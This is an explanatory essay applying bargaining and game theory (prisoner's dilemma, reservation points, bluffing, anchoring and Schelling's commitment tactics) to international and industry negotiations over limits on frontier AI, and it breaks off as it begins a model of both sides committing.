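# Early commitments and irreversible concessions in negotiations on frontier AI limits

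## What is negotiated, by whom, and the bargaining terms needed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Governments and companies have begun to bargain over limits on what developers may train, test and release. Some parties have promised restraint, or already given something up, before any deal and without knowing what the others would accept in return.

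In bargaining theory, a party makes a *concession* when it gives up something of value that another party wants. It makes a *commitment* when it takes a step that makes changing its position later impossible or harmful to itself. One move can be both. An early move can prompt the other side to match it, but it can also weaken the party that made it or leave both sides stuck in positions that no deal can satisfy. The outcome depends largely on which limit is being negotiated, who is negotiating, and what each party can fall back on if the talks fail.

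### The limits under discussion

Some proposals focus on compute, the computing power used to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a treaty that caps the compute a developer may use to train an AI system. Such a cap would slow AI without halting it, since developers could still improve their data and algorithms. The parties could later raise the cap.

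Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would base limits on capability instead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a law on frontier developers. According to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei proposes no values for those thresholds. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have a related idea, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Labs would share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and each would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, but it is harder to measure in a way that both rivals would trust.

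Amodei's other proposals concern how developers work. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could stop a training run or a release. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, not only when they sell it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait.

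Incident alerts require the least of the parties. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes near-identical wording from both governments. Even this agreement's terms need work. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the line.

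These limits affect parties differently. A compute cap mostly restricts whoever trains the largest models. An embedded evaluator sees trade secrets, which worries any company with valuable ones. An alert channel is little burden until something goes wrong, when it may require a government to admit an embarrassing failure.

### The parties

The United States and China matter most, because their companies lead the field. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, a limit that freezes everyone in place would suit one country better than the other. Other states also want a say. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" there, with human control of AI as its core principle.

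The companies bargain with each other and with governments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have asked for rules in some form. They can restrain themselves but cannot bind a competitor or a foreign state. They also do not speak for the whole industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan while startups and makers of small custom models cannot.

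By early December 2026, the leading labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump had also announced "joint guardrails" with China without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But Ya Libnan reported that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

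### Why restraint has to be negotiated

Many of the people building frontier AI want to slow down, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the companies could in theory do so at any time. Competition stands in the way, so the companies' proposals depend on others acting too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, also says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

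Game theory offers two readings of that pressure. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an *assurance game*, each side wants to hold back provided the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, built a model that can produce either one. (They call the second a coordination game.)

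In the model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The winner's payoff is W and the other country's is L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

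The table gives one country's expected payoff in each case. The last two columns use illustrative numbers (W = 100, L = 20 and x = 0.3) and differ only in the size of the shared cost.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5W + 0.5L | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)W + xL − c | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xW + (1 − x)L − c | 34 | 14 |
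| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5W + 0.5L − c | 50 | 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (66 rather than 60) or races (50 rather than 34). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 50 each, although mutual restraint would give them 60 each. When the shared cost is 30, mutual restraint is stable once the two countries reach it, because racing against a restrained rival brings only 46 instead of 60. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country that holds back alone gets 14 instead of 30.

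Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(W − L), which is 16 in this example. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c and an assurance game if it is smaller. A prisoner's dilemma is more likely when the prize for coming first is bigger or speed has a stronger effect on the odds of winning, and less likely when the shared danger is greater.

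The same ratio gives the trust required in an assurance game. A country does better by holding back if it believes the chance that its rival will also hold back is above (0.5 − x)(W − L)/c. This threshold is 16/30, or about 53 percent, with a shared cost of 30, and 20 percent with a shared cost of 80. In the prisoner's dilemma the ratio is above one, so no amount of trust is enough.

The effect of an early commitment depends on which game the countries are in. Suppose one country binds itself to the baseline pace and its rival believes it. In the assurance game, the rival now prefers to hold back too, but in the prisoner's dilemma it races, getting a payoff of 66 and leaving the restrained country with 34. An agreement can still help in the prisoner's dilemma, but it has to change the payoffs, for example through penalties for racing, as well as reassure the parties about each other's intentions.

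The dilemma eases somewhat when the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives and earn returns in the meantime, a case Abraham and colleagues also model. Suppose the shared cost is 10 and there is a 90 percent chance in any round that AGI does not arrive. Each round without AGI gives each country 2 units under mutual restraint and 1 unit in a mutual race, while a country that races alone gets 3. Restraint is then worth 78 units to each country in the long run. Racing alone for good would be worth 93 if the rival never reacted, but only about 62 if the rival answered the first breach by racing permanently. That threat works only if the rival can see the breach, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize *verification*, the means of checking that other parties keep an agreement.

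We can't tell from the model which reading fits the actual race, because that depends on beliefs about W, L, x and c that nobody can measure. Public statements conflict. Altman and Brockman warn that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, which implies a high c. Trump, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, considers the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Such statements are also moves in the bargaining, so they are weak evidence of what anyone privately believes.

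The model also assumes that both countries share one assessment of the risks, have equal payoffs and know each other's position. Dropping the first assumption makes the outcome worse. If one country puts the shared cost at 30 and the other at 10, the second will race regardless, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions, unequal payoffs, private information and sequential moves among the extensions still to be worked out. These are ordinary features of a negotiation, so the model is better at explaining why the parties need to negotiate than at predicting the terms they will reach.

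### Outside options and the room for a deal

Bargaining over terms requires a second set of tools. In a simple example, two blocs, A and B, are negotiating limits on frontier AI, and A is ahead. An agreement would be worth 100 units to them in total, counting whatever they care about, such as safety, income and influence. Without an agreement, the race continues, and A expects to get 40 units from it and B expects 25.

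Those two numbers are the blocs' *outside options*, what each party gets if there is no agreement. An outside option sets a party's *reservation point*, the worst terms it would still accept. A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 40, and B will refuse any deal that gives it less than 25, so A can get at most 75. A's share can be anywhere from 40 to 75. This range is the *zone of possible agreement*, the terms every party would accept.

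The details of a limit determine where in the zone a deal falls. A compute cap set just above A's latest training run would preserve A's lead and give A a larger share. A cap low enough for B to catch up would shift value toward B.

Together the blocs gain 35 units by agreeing, since 100 − 40 − 25 = 35. A common benchmark splits that gain equally, so each bloc gets its outside option plus 17.5, which gives A 57.5 and B 42.5. Real negotiators may settle on a different split, but the benchmark shows why outside options matter. If A could expect 50 from the race instead of 40, while B's outside option stayed at 25, the gain from a deal would shrink to 25, and splitting it equally would give A 62.5 and B 37.5. Under this benchmark, each extra unit A can expect without a deal raises its share of a deal by half a unit.

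The zone can also be empty. If A expected 80 units from the race, the two outside options would add up to 105, more than the agreement is worth, and no division could satisfy both blocs. *Deadlock* means that the parties fail to agree even though a zone of possible agreement exists, so talks that fail because the zone is empty are not deadlocked.

### Three ways a move can be irreversible

An *irreversible concession* is one whose losses or effects the giver cannot undo if the other parties give nothing in return. There are three kinds of irreversibility, which differ in strength.

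Some concessions are physically irreversible. Nobody can take back a secret once a rival has learned it, quickly replace destroyed equipment, or recover lost time. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore return to its old pace whenever it likes, which makes the delay a weak commitment about the future, but the time already spent is an irreversible concession.

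The second kind is legal. Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty capping training compute, with no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, neither could withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. They could still agree to end the treaty, but neither could lawfully withdraw just because it regretted the terms. A state could still break the law. Finke assumes that the signatories could not physically halt each other's AI development, and concludes that their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

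The third kind is reputation alone, with no legal duty behind it. In the accord they signed at the White House in September, for example, the labs voluntarily promised to "self-police", and a lab that broke that promise would mainly lose the trust of governments, customers and its own staff. How firmly such a promise binds depends on how that loss compares with the gain from breaking it. In the race with a shared cost of 10, a country gains 6 units by accelerating against a restrained rival, so a promise will hold if breaking it would lose the country 10 units. If the rival accelerates, the gain from following it rises to 16 units, and the same promise fails.

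## Why parties misjudge each other's reservation points

When blocs A and B divided the gains from an agreement, each knew what the other could expect without one. Real negotiators have to guess, and each side has a reason to overstate its outside option. Under an equal split, A's share rose by 5 units when its outside option rose from 40 to 50. A would gain the same 5 units if its option stayed at 40 but it persuaded B that it was 50.

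B can do the same. Suppose A claims to expect 60 units from the race and B claims to expect 45. The claims total 105, but an agreement is worth only 100, so the zone of possible agreement looks empty when it is really 35 units wide. If neither side backs down, the talks end in deadlock.

Negotiators misjudge each other partly because of bluffing, but they also make honest mistakes about what the other side wants. Some of these mistakes persist even after long experience.

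### What bluffing costs

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) built a model that quantifies the harm when parties don't know each other's reservation points. The seller's cost is the lowest price she would accept, and the buyer's value is the highest price he would pay. Each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. They write down their prices simultaneously. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no deal, and they cannot try again.

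If a seller raises her ask slightly and the buyer's bid still exceeds the new ask, the price rises by half the increase. If the bid only just met the old ask, she loses the sale and its profit. A seller who asks exactly her cost would make no profit on that sale, so she loses nothing by asking slightly more. The buyer has the same reason to bid below his value.

The parties are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing its own bidding rule. In the equilibrium with linear rules, the seller asks two thirds of her cost plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two thirds of his value plus 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.3 therefore asks 0.45. Against buyers who follow their rule, asking 0.3 would get her a deal 67.5 percent of the time and an average profit of 0.076, counting failed negotiations as zero. Asking 0.45 gets her a deal only 45 percent of the time but raises her average profit by a third,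 to 0.101.

With these rules, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The seller with a cost of 0.3 sells to a buyer with a value of 0.6, at a price of about 0.47. She fails to sell to a buyer with a value of 0.5, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would leave both better off.

Half of all possible pairs could gain from a deal, but only 9/32 of all pairs, or 28 percent, make one. So 7 of every 16 pairs that could gain from a deal fail to reach one. These failures all occur where there was little to gain, so the pairs that do agree still realize 27/32 of the total possible gain, or 84 percent.

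The margin of 1/4 scales with the range of plausible reservation points. If both parties' points could lie anywhere in the same range of 60 units, a deal would need a zone at least 15 units wide. In AI talks, bluffing should therefore do the most harm to modest agreements between parties that know little about each other.

The linear rules are only one possible equilibrium. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many others. In the worst of them, every seller asks 1, every buyer bids 0, and nobody trades. No seller can gain by asking less, since the buyer offers nothing, and no buyer can gain by bidding more.

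In eight experiments, *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* found that participants captured a large part of the available gain and bid broadly as the linear rules predict. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also reports a good match with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution, but only after each participant had bargained for 50 rounds, practice that governments negotiating a first treaty on frontier AI do not have.

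Diplomats can also resume talks the next day, which is not possible in the model. A seller who asked 0.45 and heard a bid of 0.42 would surely want to continue. But if both parties expect a second round, each has a reason to start further from its true limit. In the model of *Bargaining with incomplete information*, talks extend over time and the parties gradually reveal their private information, faster when delay hurts them more. Waiting can then help a party persuade the other that it has a good outside option, because a party with such an option can tolerate delay. In a race, however, the systems under negotiation keep improving while the parties wait.

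### Why no procedure can rescue every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under certain conditions, no bargaining procedure, even with a skilled mediator, can save every mutually beneficial deal that bluffing would destroy. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object. Each knows only its own reservation point, the two points are independent of each other, and the ranges in which they may lie overlap. Either party may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

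The proof covers all procedures at once using a simplification called the *revelation principle*. Whatever the rules of a negotiation, one can imagine that each party confidentially reports its reservation point to a coordinator, who then carries out the outcome that the parties' own strategies would have produced. So it is enough to study procedures in which the parties report honestly, and to work out what makes honesty in each party's interest.

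Under one honest procedure, if the reported value exceeds the reported cost, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But with a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.6, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.6, and an outside sponsor has to supply the missing 0.3. Averaged over all pairs of cost and value, the shortfall is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that any procedure that always finds the deal needs at least this large a subsidy. Since the average gain from trade is also 1/6, the sponsor would have to pay as much as the deals are worth.

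Without a sponsor, no procedure can do better than Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium in this example. A mediator who wants a profit makes the outcome worse, because the most profitable scheme allows a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2.

The theorem's conditions limit what it implies for treaties. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is below 0.4 and the buyer's value is above 0.6, a price of 0.5 always works. A treaty on frontier AI would be similar if every party knew that all of them considered an unrestricted race disastrous. They could still argue about shares, but fixed, moderate terms would be safe to propose.

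Reservation points can also be easier to handle when they have only a few widely separated possible values rather than a continuous range. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only if the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and in that case both sides would accept a price of 2. Negotiators who know that a rival is either seriously interested or not interested at all may need only one well-chosen proposal.

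Real talks on AI also differ from the theorem's setting because they concern many issues, not one object. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies the simpler case of two parties who negotiate over two assets. A more important difference is that one party's private information may change what a deal is worth to the other. If an American lab has evidence that its next model would escape control, China also has reason to want a limit. Sharing such evidence could widen the zone of possible agreement, although the recipient may wonder what the sender left out.

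The theorem means that talks can fail even when no party is stupid or acting in bad faith. Better drafting or chairing cannot reduce that risk to zero as long as reservation points stay hidden and every party can walk away. The theorem does not imply that an AI treaty is impossible, or even unlikely.

### Mistakes that experience does not correct

The parties in these models bluff but reason perfectly, whereas real negotiators make systematic errors even when nobody is deceiving them. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* (Larrick and Wu, 2007) reports three studies in which negotiators estimated the other side's limit. They consistently took the zone of possible agreement to be smaller than it was, and so overestimated the share they had won. According to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007), the student participants believed on average that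 they had captured 56 to 72 percent of the available gain, even though the researchers used cash incentives to encourage accurate estimates. The true average was 50 percent, because the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100.

Larrick and Wu's explanation is that bargaining corrects overestimates of what the other side will concede, but not underestimates. Take bloc A again, which could get up to 75 units from B. If A wrongly believes B will concede at most 65, it asks for 65 or less, B agrees, and A's belief seems confirmed. If A instead believes B will concede as much as 85, it asks for 80, B keeps refusing, and A has to revise its estimate. Suppose three negotiators start with estimates of 65, 75 and 85, which are right on average. After bargaining, their estimates may be 65, 75 and 75, which average below 72.

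Negotiators who misjudge the other side's reservation point can still feel satisfied with the deal. Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?* illustrates this with a car sale in which the seller would have accepted $150 less. The buyer probably never knew, or he would have held out. Negotiators who always believe they have done well have little reason to examine their methods, but long-term relationships may benefit if both sides are satisfied.

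The small-zone error is not universal. In some other bargaining games, participants made the opposite error, thinking their counterparts could concede more than they really could, and the more optimistic participants tended to earn more. But Larrick and Wu identify conditions that make the small-zone error likely to persist, and diplomacy fits them well because negotiators rarely learn afterwards how far the other side would have gone.

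People also misjudge which issues divide them. Thompson and Hastie's *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* found that negotiators begin by assuming a fixed sum, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This showed up in numerical estimates, rating scales and participants' think-aloud comments. Many negotiators dropped the assumption as they talked. Those who missed or underestimated the room for joint gain earned less.

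A negotiator who assumes that two issues matter equally to both sides will not look for trades that could leave both better off. Suppose A and B must agree on how high to set a compute cap and how far inspections should reach. Getting its way on the cap is worth 30 units to A and 10 to B, while getting its way on inspections is worth 10 to A and 30 to B. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 20. If A decides the cap and B decides the inspections, each gets 30.

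Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice when they wanted the same thing as the other side, and settled for something worse. This mistake appeared to be unrelated to the fixed-sum error, so correcting one may not correct the other. Negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. A side that commits to its terms before learning those interests gives up some of this advantage.

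Who makes a proposal can also distort how people judge it. The psychologist Lee Ross discusses this effect, *reactive devaluation*, in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). In a Cold War experiment, Constance Stillinger, Ross and colleagues showed Americans the same proposal for cutting nuclear arms and varied only who had supposedly made it. People thought less of the proposal when they believed it came from the Soviets.

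A concession can lose value in the recipient's eyes just because a rival offered it, even though an arms proposal would remove the same weapons whoever drafted it. Some suspicion is reasonable, since a rival knows its own interests and seldom proposes something that hurts them. But when the giver counts what it gave up and the recipient sees little reason to give anything back, each concludes that the other is harder to satisfy than it is. This could easily happen in talks on AI. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

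Ideas of fairness can also lead parties to misjudge each other's reservation points. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Participants' views of a fair outcome favored their own side, and the stronger this bias was, the longer the strikes lasted. More background information about the dispute increased the bias, as did unequal strike costs. The bias was weaker after negotiation than before it. In AI talks, the leading country may think it fair to freeze everyone's current position, while the country behind may think it fair to let everyone reach the same level. Each could sincerely believe that the other's proposal was a bluff.

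### Whether to make the first offer

A party unsure of its rival's limit has to decide whether to make the first offer. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which the party that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better outcome. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency of later judgments to move toward a number already proposed.

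The advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information inconsistent with that offer. This information was the opponent's alternatives to a deal in the first experiment, the opponent's reservation price in the second, and the negotiator's own target in the third. A party that works these out before the talks should be harder to anchor.

Later research has made the case for going first less certain. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. First movers did better by 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and estimates corrected for this ranged from an advantage of 0.32 to a disadvantage of 0.13. There is stronger evidence that an ambitious first offer gets a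 better outcome than a moderate one, with an uncorrected effect of 1.14, though several corrections shrink that considerably too.

In the same analysis, ambitious first offers led to more failed negotiations and left recipients less satisfied. The result on failures comes from only seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue, but it held up under every test for publication bias.

Petrowsky and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but buyers also thought the talks were more likely to fail, largely because they felt angry and found the seller unpleasant. A second experiment, on the sale of a café with several issues to settle, showed the same pattern, but the opening offer influenced counteroffers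 less. Talks on AI limits also involve many issues, so an opening number should have less influence there than in a negotiation over price alone.

An offer can also inform the other side. Loschelder and colleagues (2016), in *The Information-anchoring model of first-offers*, ran three experiments that varied how much an opening offer revealed about the sender's priorities. Senders who revealed nothing had the usual advantage, but those who revealed their priorities did worse than the recipients. Self-interested recipients used this knowledge to pretend to care about issues that mattered little to them, then gave these up in exchange for something they wanted. Recipients who cared about the other side's outcome did not do this.

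Revealing information can hurt a negotiator even when the parties want the same result. *When to Make the First Move*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes earlier experiments by Loschelder and colleagues in which negotiators who opened by revealing compatible interests earned lower profits, because recipients used the information to extract more concessions.

A third danger for the first mover follows from Larrick and Wu's finding. If A believes B will concede no more than 60, but B's true limit is 75, A may open by asking for 60. B accepts at once, and A gets 15 units less than B would have conceded. Petrowsky and colleagues call this *mis-anchoring*. Moving first is therefore most attractive to a party that knows its rival's limit well and can name a figure without revealing its own priorities.

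A company or government that makes an early public concession on frontier AI often reveals which restraints it can accept before it has learned much about what others can accept. This matters less if the audience wants the pledge to succeed. With a rival looking for an advantage, a party might do better to propose a demanding exchange and keep its priorities private.

### From pairs of students to states

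Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals. In Petrowsky and colleagues' analysis, all but 8 of the 374 results came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios, and 357 concerned one-time encounters. Of the 90 studies, 77 used samples from Western societies. These conditions are unlike those of a delegation that negotiates for years under instructions from its government.

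There are reasons to expect states to make smaller errors than students do. States employ specialists to study the other side, and they can wait and spy. During the Washington naval conference of 1921, for example, American codebreakers read Japan's cables and learned what Japan would accept. And if an opening offer angers one official, that official's colleagues may stay calm.

But organizations can make some errors worse. Colleagues who share a suspicion of a rival may confirm each other's reading of its proposals, and leaders who have attacked a rival in public will find it awkward to praise its offers. States also get less feedback than students in experiments, who can learn the other side's true limit from the experimenter afterward.

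The argument from incentives transfers best to negotiations on AI limits, because a government that benefits from seeming inflexible has a reason to seem so, whatever its psychology. Larrick and Wu's mechanism also transfers fairly well, since it needs only a party that accepts a deal without learning what else was possible. The sizes of the anchoring effects transfer least well. Effects measured in standard deviations among students bargaining over a factory can't usefully predict how far an opening offer would shift a compute cap.

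### What is hidden in talks on frontier AI

The size of the American lead is the most obvious unknown. The seven-month figure that Finke uses comes from Emberson (2026). Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, so a lab's unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller. The lead also differs from one task to another, which a single figure cannot capture. The gap can also change during the talks. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months.

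The estimate of A's lead matters because the parties use it to value their outside options. Suppose, for illustration, that A's outside option is worth 40 and B's is worth 25 when A leads by seven months, and that each further month moves 2 units from B's outside option to A's.

| A's lead | A's outside option | B's outside option | A's share in an equal split of the gain | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
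| 3 months | 32 | 33 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 7 months | 40 | 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 12 months | 50 | 15 | 67.5 | 32.5 |

Now suppose A believes that its lead is 12 months, while B believes it is three. Both want to split the gain equally, and neither bluffs. B offers A 49.5, which A rejects because it expects 50 from the race. A offers B 32.5, which B rejects because it expects 33. Both offers fail because the parties disagree about A's lead, even though any deal that gives A between 50 and 67 would satisfy both on their own beliefs.

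A could try to settle the disagreement by showing B its best unreleased model. But proving its lead this way can be an irreversible concession, because B might learn how to build a similar model or respond by racing harder.

Beliefs about catastrophic risk are even harder to observe, and the parties have reasons both to reveal and to hide them. If A's leaders privately fear a disaster enough to value the race at 30 instead of 40, an equal split of the gains from agreement gives them 52.5 instead of 57.5. They benefit from hiding their alarm if the rival would use it against them, but they also benefit from showing it if that convinces the rival that racing is dangerous for everyone.

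Finke argues that because governments saw nuclear war as an unacceptable danger, they agreed to international inspections that might otherwise have seemed too expensive or intrusive. If so, a government's real view of AI risk affects its reservation point on verification as well as on the limits themselves. A rival that misjudges that view may never ask for inspections that the government would have accepted.

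Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in The Korea Times, wants Washington and Beijing to focus on this problem. She argues that they should show each other what they fear and what they are doing about it, without seeking a package deal, and keep these talks separate from tariffs and access to chips. Much is still undisclosed. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year.

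Bargaining theory partly supports separating the exchange of information from talks on limits. A party has less reason to misstate its fears when it isn't bargaining. But both governments know that talks on limits may follow, and whatever they reveal now will shape the terms then. Disclosure should work best for facts that help both sides and weaken neither, such as how a particular model failed a safety test.

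The last unknown is what the parties' own political systems would approve. A US president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. If the president would settle for 40 units but the Senate would reject anything below 55, the zone shrinks from 40–75 to 55–75. Openness between governments helps less here, because the president may not know the Senate's limit either. When an American negotiator insists that the Senate would never accept a proposal, the other side has to judge whether the negotiator believes this or is using it as a bargaining tactic.

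## Commitment as a bargaining tactic, and how it ends in deadlock

An American negotiator's claim that the Senate would reject a proposal is hard to dismiss if the Senate has already voted against it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by making such claims true, which means giving up its own freedom to yield. The essay later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

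In his main example, the seller of a house knows that it is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Without saying anything false, he has left the seller to choose between taking $16,000 and keeping the house.

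The seller could undermine the bet by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third person would collect nothing. The bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third person is hard to reach or persuade.

The same tactic would work for bloc A, which gets 57.5 of the 100 units in a deal with bloc B if they split the gain equally. If A visibly binds itself to reject anything below 70, B accepts the remaining 30 because it would get only 25 without a deal. But suppose A has misjudged B, whose outside option is 35. Any deal giving A between 40 and 65 would have suited both blocs, but A's commitment has ruled them all out.

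### How negotiators tie their own hands

Governments can't usually make such bets, but Schelling describes several substitutes. One is to make public statements that turn opinion at home against any retreat. For example, leaders who promised voters never to admit foreign inspectors to AI labs would lose political support if they later let them in. The tactic works only if the public learns both the original demand and the final terms, so parties that fear deadlock may agree to negotiate in secret.

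A legislature can also fix the position in advance. If a president is free to get the best deal available, other governments may expect him to concede rather than go home with nothing. He cannot concede if Congress has set the terms by law and will not meet again in time to change them. The US Senate did something similar when it voted on its conditions for a climate treaty before the 1997 Kyoto conference.

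A party can get a similar effect by sending an agent who cannot change their instructions or who has different incentives. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more credibly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. Reputation also helps a party conducting many negotiations. An AI company that deals with regulators in 30 countries could refuse one of them an inspection by arguing that the other 29 would want the same.

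Schelling adds that commitments to principles are more convincing than commitments to numbers. A union would struggle to persuade anyone that it could never accept less than $2.07½ an hour, but it might credibly insist on a cost-of-living rule that happens to produce that figure. In AI talks, "the same cap for everyone" would be easier to defend than a particular amount of compute. Principles are also easier to reinterpret, so a rival can help the committed party retreat without looking weak by arguing that a modest concession is consistent with the principle.

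These methods are not equally available to everyone. Schelling notes that democracies and dictatorships may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion. The methods can also be hard to undo. The political scientist Robert Putnam warned in 1988 that rallying voters behind a negotiating position may permanently change their attitudes, so that they later oppose the compromise their leaders want.

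Schelling's examples illustrate the tactic but do not show how often it works, and he concedes that observers can rarely tell whether negotiators use it deliberately. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his work on bargaining, argues that he relied too heavily on microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War, and that he misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as evidence. However, Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he continually saw his ideas at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

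### Committing to a demand or to a concession

All of these methods commit a party to a demand. A party can also commit itself to a concession, which moves the terms against it. Suppose A irrevocably slows its own AI development before any deal. Its outside option falls from 40 to 35, because it would now do worse in a race, and B's rises from 25 to 30. An equal split of the gain then gives A 52.5 units instead of 57.5. A's share falls by 5 units, whereas committing to reject anything below 70 raised it by 12.5. Slowing down weakens A's bargaining position, but A may have other good reasons to do it, such as reducing the danger or encouraging B to respond.

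A government can make both kinds of commitment in one announcement. If it passes a law capping its companies' training compute and forbids its diplomats to discuss any lower cap, it has conceded the cap and committed itself to conceding no more.

A promise to carry out a deal, by contrast, need not favor either side's terms. It makes agreement possible when each party would otherwise expect the other to cheat. Schelling points out that corporations benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be held to its word.

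### When both sides try to commit

If A can bind itself to a demand, B can too. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, with each offer final once its author signs it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible terms.

The economist Vincent Crawford modeled this idea formally in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen extended his model in 2008. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) summarizes both results. A simplified game shows how they work.

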